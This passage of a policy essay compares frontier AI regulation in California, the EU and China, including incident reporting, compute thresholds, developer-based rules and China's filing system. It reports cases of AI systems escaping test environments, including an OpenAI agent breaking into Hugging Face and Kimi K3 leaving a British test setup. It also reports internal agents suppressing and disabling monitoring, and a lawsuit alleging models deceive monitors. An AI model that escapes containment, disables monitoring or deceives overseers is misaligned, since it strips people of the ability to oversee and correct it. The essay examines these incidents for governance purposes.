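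It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to California as a critical safety incident. The break-in does not seem to have caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it could qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, so that exception probably does not apply. The incident would still qualify only if the escape involved deception and revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

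EU law may cover more cases. Kwon and Casper note that its duty to report serious incidents applies across a model's whole life cycle, so it could include a model that is still being tested.

A later problem fits California's deception category better. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

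### What is California suing over?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Press accounts centre on two claims, neither of which needs a law written for AI. One is that OpenAI became a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The other is that its safety promises are deceptive because its models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

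OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also cited stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published since the incident.

The nuisance claim, if it succeeds, would fill a large gap. It does not depend on training compute, revenue or whether the developer has released anything, so it could cover a start-up's internal tests. But it relies on a court acting after the event, and nobody knows yet whether the court will accept it.

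The deception claim applies to fewer cases because it requires a promise to compare with the company's conduct. A developer that has published nothing about safety is harder to accuse of misleading people. SB 53 limits this advantage by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but smaller ones still don't have to.

### What if the agents had been Chinese?

If a company in Hangzhou had run the same test, the Interim Measures would not have applied, because they exempt research and internal use. The company's own ethics committee should have judged beforehand whether the test was safe enough. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes self-review by institutions as the core of China's AI ethics review system.

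The May 2026 guidelines on agents address this kind of failure, but it is unclear whether they are binding and whether they cover agents in internal testing. Framework 3.0 did not appear until September.

The general duty to report network incidents might have brought the matter to the authorities' attention. Breaking into a computer system is also a crime in China, but it would be hard to prosecute someone for an attack that no person ordered or intended.

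China's standards administration, 国家标准委 (2026), has commissioned a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for agent applications. Unlike the recommended standard behind filing, it would bind companies directly. The word "applications" suggests that the standard is meant for finished products, so an agent in a laboratory test could still fall outside it.

Hugging Face, the victim in the real case, analysed the break-in with a Chinese open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work, according to The Straits Times. Regulators worry that open-weight models can be run without a provider's safeguards, but in this case that helped the victim investigate.

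### Kimi K3 and the British test environment

On 6 August 2026, the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a hacking test environment that Britain's AI Security Institute developed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). The finding was the company's, not the British government's. Turkey's state news agency says the institute also runs the environment.

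Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli yapay zeka modeli "Kimi K3", İngiltere hükümetinin test ortamından kaçmayı başardı* (2026) gives a rather mild account of the escape, in which Kimi K3 reached the internet through a gap in the environment's setup and found the answer to its test problem. Frontier Security said the model gained no unauthorised access to anyone else's website or service. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had experienced similar breaches, so the case is poor evidence that Chinese models are unusually hard to contain.

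Chinese rules required very little of Moonshot in this case. The Interim Measures cover its public chatbot on the mainland but probably not its published weights, and certainly not a test in another country. Export registration did not begin until October.

Under the remaining rules, the ethics measures, Moonshot should have reviewed the project during development. If Kimi K3 was on the list for expert review, the breakout might also have counted as a reason to restart the process, but Moonshot could not have recalled the weights even after a new review.

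The British institute and its American counterpart tested the model and published the results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, which is much closer to the danger that worries people than anything in China's filing standard. No Chinese rule required Moonshot to wait for the results or act on them.

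If Moonshot had been a Californian company, it would have needed only a basic report if it passed the compute test alone. If it had also passed the revenue test, it would have needed a framework and a full transparency report.

The escape itself would probably not have been a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and the model apparently took advantage of a mistake in the setup. The reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what the model does on someone else's machines, so Moonshot might have learned of the escape from the news.

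The faulty test environment would not have been fixed if Moonshot had been based in California either. SB 53 and the Interim Measures regulate developers and providers, and neither requires outside testers, in their role as testers, to keep a model contained. Better laws for developers would do little to prevent a tester's mistake, although a company's framework could require the company to choose its testers carefully.

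### What if the strongest models never leave the company?

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and some have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

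Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Kwon and Casper give good reasons to agree. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or start training runs. They also point out that internal use comes before public release. If a company's most capable model helps design the next one, decisions that no outsider can see affect the products the public later uses.

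Under SB 53, a company that keeps a model to itself still has all the internal duties in the table, including the confidential summaries. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because it never deploys the model. The public might therefore learn less about a model the company considers too dangerous to release than about an ordinary chatbot.

California could read the summaries but could not use SB 53 to order the company to stop using the model. The state's suit against OpenAI may show whether a court is willing to order something similar. New York will also receive summaries from January. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

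Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis of some riskier internal models, which fills part of the gap in public information. The policy's test works well when the main worry is that a model is hard to control, but Anthropic decides whether the model meets it.

A company in Hangzhou that made the same choice would not have to file the model. It is unclear whether the company would have any further duty after the ethics review during development. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

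China also has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic advocates, although The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. The export controls would also have no effect while the model stayed in China under Chinese ownership, even if the company's own engineers found it hard to contain.

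## Should rules attach to the service, the model or the developer?

The Hangzhou company that keeps its strongest model in-house has few duties because China's main rules attach to public services. Rules attached to the model or the company could cover it, but they would have their own gaps and burden different people.

### The case for regulating services

Regulators can easily examine a public service by opening an account and asking questions. They can do this, and order the provider to correct the service or shut it down, without knowing how the developer trained the model. Rules on services also leave laboratories free to experiment, which was probably the point of China's 2023 exemption for research.

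The closest American argument is that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. Perault (2025) makes this case for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He points out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no special rules for how hammers are made. He adds that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to complicated rules, while start-ups cannot. The technologist Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), wanted rules for high-risk areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, because holding the makers of general-purpose tools liable would leave only big businesses able to make them.

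Perault wants prosecutors to enforce existing laws after somebody causes harm, whereas the CAC checks a chatbot before launch. Neither approach regulates what developers do inside the lab.

One objection to regulating by use is that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee compared regulating the most extreme risks use by use to a "losing game of whac-a-mole" (testimony on openparliament.ca). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), adds that some dangers arise during training. Unlike Perault's hammer, a model may learn to deceive people, and its users, who may be the ones it deceives, will generally be unable to tell.

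Rules on use can also burden far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, under consideration until March 2025, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs or services. An employer advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Perault could fairly reply that he wants better enforcement of existing laws rather than a bill like this.

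Another argument against regulating only the company closest to the customer is theoretical. A researcher writing in Fast Company Middle East describes a game-theoretic model in which a general-purpose developer and a company that adapts its AI each decide how much to spend on safety and performance. Weak safety rules that apply only to the adapting company can backfire because the developer changes its choices in response. The model does not measure the effects of any actual law, so it is a reason for caution rather than evidence that China's service rules have had this effect.

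### Why do lawmakers count training compute?

The case for regulating models is that a model can carry the same dangerous ability into every setting where it is used. The same weights can run in a chatbot, in an agent or on the computer of a stranger who downloaded them, so one good test before release could inform decisions about all three.

Lawmakers then need a way to pick out the models that deserve the effort, and most have chosen training compute. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the original reasons: for a given type of model, compute correlated strongly with capability, and it was fairly easy to define and measure. A high threshold would also exempt small developers automatically, since the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A company can also estimate compute before training starts, while it can still change its plans.

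The threshold of 10^26 operations has a weaker basis than the choice of compute as the measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order adopted it before any model on the market had reached it, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, used it too. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, no research suggested that models become especially dangerous at that point. Supporters mostly meant it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

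### Does compute still track capability?

Training compute tracks a model's capability less closely than it did. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and which does better on many tasks when given more time to think. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think California's SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

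A threshold based on training compute does not count the compute a model uses to produce answers. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it needs about 10^16, a hundred times as many, but its training compute is the same.

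*Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on earlier research, lists four ways a developer can reach frontier capability while staying below a threshold: giving a model extra thinking time, fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, or expanding a model it already has. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado adds distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that clause.

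Thresholds also cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Maldonado reports that Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. Maldonado also cites the research group Epoch AI, which projects that about 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A test meant for a handful of models would then cover many that were far behind the frontier.

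The usual reply is to raise the compute threshold over time, and the European Commission can already amend the EU's. Raising it would deal with the growing number of models above it, but o1-mini would fall even further below it. To catch models like o1-mini, regulators need another test alongside compute. The EU's AI Act lets them consider a model's size, its results on capability tests and its number of business users.

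Developers might also cheat on compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, Britain and the 2023 American order all relied on compute figures from the developers themselves, with no independent technical check. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, given the chance of being caught. That is a good answer to outright lying, but it is less convincing about creative accounting, which may be legal. For example, a developer has to decide whether to count failed training runs or the compute it used to generate artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated and discarded work would let developers game the threshold.

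Maldonado would rather define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and have a federal testing centre keep the definition up to date. This definition is closer to what people worry about, but a developer cannot know whether a model meets it until the model has been trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has an incentive not to look. A regulator could reduce that incentive by requiring tests of every model above a modest compute threshold, then imposing heavier duties on those with the worst results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts advising the state, similarly concludes that compute works best as an inexpensive first filter.

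### Why regulate the developer?

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier rules to attach mainly to large AI companies. Their illustrative threshold would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would include a start-up that spends that much but has no revenue, which California does not require to have a framework.

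Proponents of attaching rules to the developer mainly argue that many dangers come from how a company works and can't be found by examining any single model. An intruder might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models contained. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is far below a compute threshold. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for instance if one is a capable agent and the other can provide detailed information about pathogens.

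Cases since the paper appeared support this. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run for its contractors because of a setting on the company's own platforms, so testing the model more carefully would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's test environment contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

A rule for companies also avoids defining when a model is new, which is hard when developers keep fine-tuning models and adding tools. A company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability in the models it trains, stores or deploys, and report big decisions in between. This would help with a model that changes a little every day after its last assessment.

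Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a manufacturer can rarely make a medicine more dangerous after shipping it. The bank comparison works well for hosted models. Published weights are more like a medicine, except that other people can alter them.

*The California Report* contains the main criticism of rules that select companies by general characteristics. It uses DeepSeek to show that a small company can build an influential and possibly risky model, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by headcount. A general size test could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The $1 billion test avoids most of these problems because it counts only AI spending, but it would still miss a company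 that built a dangerous model cheaply. LawAI preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to tests based on the developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan address two other objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators have long experience treating related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious. The second, harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to many companies behind the frontier. They reply that the leading companies would still need special rules, but admit that for everyone else "we do not have any very good answer".

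The possible triggers compare as follows.

| Trigger | When is the answer known? | Who could check it? | What does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a service to the public | At launch | Anyone | Internal use |
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Operators of the computing centre | Small models that reason for a long time or imitate larger ones |
| Tested capability | After training | Outside testers with access to the model | Dangers that nobody tests for |
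| Annual spending on AI research | Before or during the year, from budgets | Auditors | Capable models that cost little |

A law can also use one criterion to decide whom it covers and regulate something else. SB 53 selects companies by compute and revenue, then requires them to explain how they manage internal use of their models and protect the weights. Two months before California adopted the law, Ball and Ramakrishnan described this kind of mixture as a sensible intermediate step.

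### Could Beijing add capability tests to filing?

In August 2026, Hogue-Spears argued that China would need to add very little to its filing system, and would need "no new legal theory", to deal with a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5. Regulators could write new standards that require providers to disclose advanced hacking and autonomous abilities, review a model again after it is retrained or given new tools, and attach conditions to a filing about who may use the model.

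Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, make a more detailed proposal. They would make approval of a filing depend on two additions:

- The model passes tests for dangerous capabilities, for which the CAC could use an existing set from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.
- The company has a safety framework that names several capability thresholds above the current model's level, and the safeguards it will add at each one.

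A filing requirement is clearly needed because Chinese companies publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and just nine had results available by launch. Many of the older models were presumably too weak to be dangerous, and the companies may have run other tests privately. But outsiders cannot check, and a filing requirement would at least give regulators the results.

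The practical case is also good, because the filing procedure already includes tests with pass marks. Officials would need a separate pass mark for each serious danger instead of one average. If the developer planned to publish the weights, officials would also need test results for a retrained copy, like the one OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss-120b.

The two additions would close different gaps.

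| Situation | Capability tests at filing | Filing that also requires a company framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for the mainland public | Covered | Covered |
| Filed model that later gets new tools | Covered if the change requires a new test | Covered if the framework requires a new test |
| Published weights of a filed model | Tested only if the developer publishes the filed version | Covered if the framework includes publication |
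| Stronger internal model at a company with a public chatbot | Not covered | Perhaps covered |
| Any model at a company with no public service in mainland China | Not covered | Not covered |

The "perhaps" entry depends on how far the CAC can use the filing number. Almost every large Chinese developer wants to run a public chatbot, so the CAC could use the number as leverage to obtain promises about the rest of the company's work. But the agency probably could not withhold a number because of a purely internal model, which the Interim Measures exempt. Doing so would probably need a new legal basis, such as the planned AI law.

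If the only required check is at public release, it comes too late for internal use, however good the tests are, because the company doesn't have to run them until it wants to launch. A stricter check could even make matters slightly worse by giving companies a reason to keep their strongest models in-house and file weaker ones.

A single test also becomes outdated. A Fortune article (2026) argues for continuous evaluation in real use, because a certifier can hardly predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when it was certified. Hogue-Spears suggests a new review after a system is retrained or given new tools, which would partly address this problem. Such a review would work for a filed service, where officials can see that the product has changed, but not for an internal agent.

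Hogue-Spears also predicted that Beijing would prefer monitored APIs to downloadable weights for its most capable models. The October export draft does not restrict API access, but it would grant automatic licences for new open releases. So far the government has been more relaxed about open weights than he expected.

### Should every frontier developer have a legal duty?

Rules could instead attach to the developer. Every frontier developer would have to test its models for dangerous capabilities, secure them and report on internal use, whether or not it had written a framework or launched a service. This would cover the internal models that filing misses and Western companies without a framework.

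A legal minimum would also go further than the American state laws, which mostly make a company follow its own policy. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It says all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own commitments. Under a legal minimum, a company could not remove a duty by rewriting its policy.

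Somebody would have to decide what counts as adequate, and governments are short of people who can do so. Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation like those in American finance, whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Companies could appeal to a supervising government agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, or that its rules would stifle development. Lawfare responds that careful design of the body's governance and of the agency's supervision can limit both risks. That is plausible, but it may be hard to find experts who have never worked for a frontier developer, because there are only a handful of them.

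A general duty would cover few small developers, though concern for them is the usual reason for resisting one. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, far more than almost any university can afford. The objection would be stronger against a duty as broad as China's ethics measures, which apply to universities and companies of all sizes, if it required expensive weapons tests for every project. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that compute or cost thresholds are unlikely to protect start-ups for long. A revenue test protects them better, but only by exempting even a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model.

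Academics are more likely to modify someone else's model than to train their own at the frontier. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring those who modify a model to test it for new dangers, or requiring the original developer to limit what others can change. Testing could be too expensive for a university department that fine-tunes an open model to read medieval manuscripts. Limits on the original developer would avoid that cost, but they are hard to combine with open weights. A sensible compromise would require new tests only for changes likely to add dangerous abilities, though regulators would have to specify which changes those are.

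Companies might also try to stay below the threshold. One that planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and lose very little capability. This soon stops working for a company at the frontier, because its competitors move on to runs ten times as large. The incentive matters more for companies slightly behind, which can distil a strong model or rely on long reasoning. A spending test is harder to avoid, since a company cannot easily cut its research budget and keep up. Under either test, regulators should not let companies decide whether a law applies to them. *The California Report* cites an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide, which resulted in "widespread null compliance".

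Developers abroad are the hardest to regulate, since those with no customers or assets in a country can ignore its fines. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) suggests that governments regulate domestic companies that build on foreign models. This would work for a hospital in Ohio that uses Kimi, because regulators can find and penalize it, but not for a criminal who downloads the same weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes selling the latest AI chips only to developers that accept oversight. This would be a stronger measure, but it would require the countries that make the chips to cooperate, and it could not undo earlier releases.

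For catastrophic risk, the case for attaching rules to the developer is still the strongest of the three, because service rules leave out internal use and model rules depend on drawing boundaries between models. Compute and AI spending would together be a reasonable first filter for deciding which developers to cover. A country would still need service rules for ordinary consumer harms and some way of dealing with foreign model weights.

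### Which disagreements are about facts?

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers can test how well training compute predicts hacking ability in current models, and how much capability survives distillation. They can find out what a set of dangerous-capability tests costs a company with fifty employees. They can also study whether small developers can build seriously dangerous models. This is probably the most important factual question for Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, because if many can, a rule that covers only a few large companies will miss much of the danger.

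Other disputes are about what the rules are for. The CAC's system mainly controls the content that services provide to the public. For that purpose, it makes sense to apply the rules only once a service is public, and the exemption for research is hardly a flaw. Someone who worries about an agent escaping from a laboratory will see the same exemption as a serious gap. Perault gives great weight to competition and consumer protection, so he may accept that the law will miss some dangerous models. People who fear a single catastrophic accident will accept higher costs for start-ups. The two sides could want different thresholds even if they agreed on every forecast.

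China's aims may be broadening. Zhang and colleagues note that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. According to AI Safety in China, a 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, put much more emphasis on frontier risks than the organization's earlier publications did. The report proposed emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments as well as halting the deployment of models.

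Adding capability tests to filing would serve these newer aims but also give more power to an agency that censors political speech. Ball raised a related worry about the United States in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, predicting that political pressure would lead a regulator of models to block many beneficial uses. A narrow mandate could reduce that risk, for example by letting the agency refuse a model only for failing a published test on weapons or hacking. Such a mandate would fit awkwardly at the CAC, because the same officials would still be checking the model's answers about Chinese politics.
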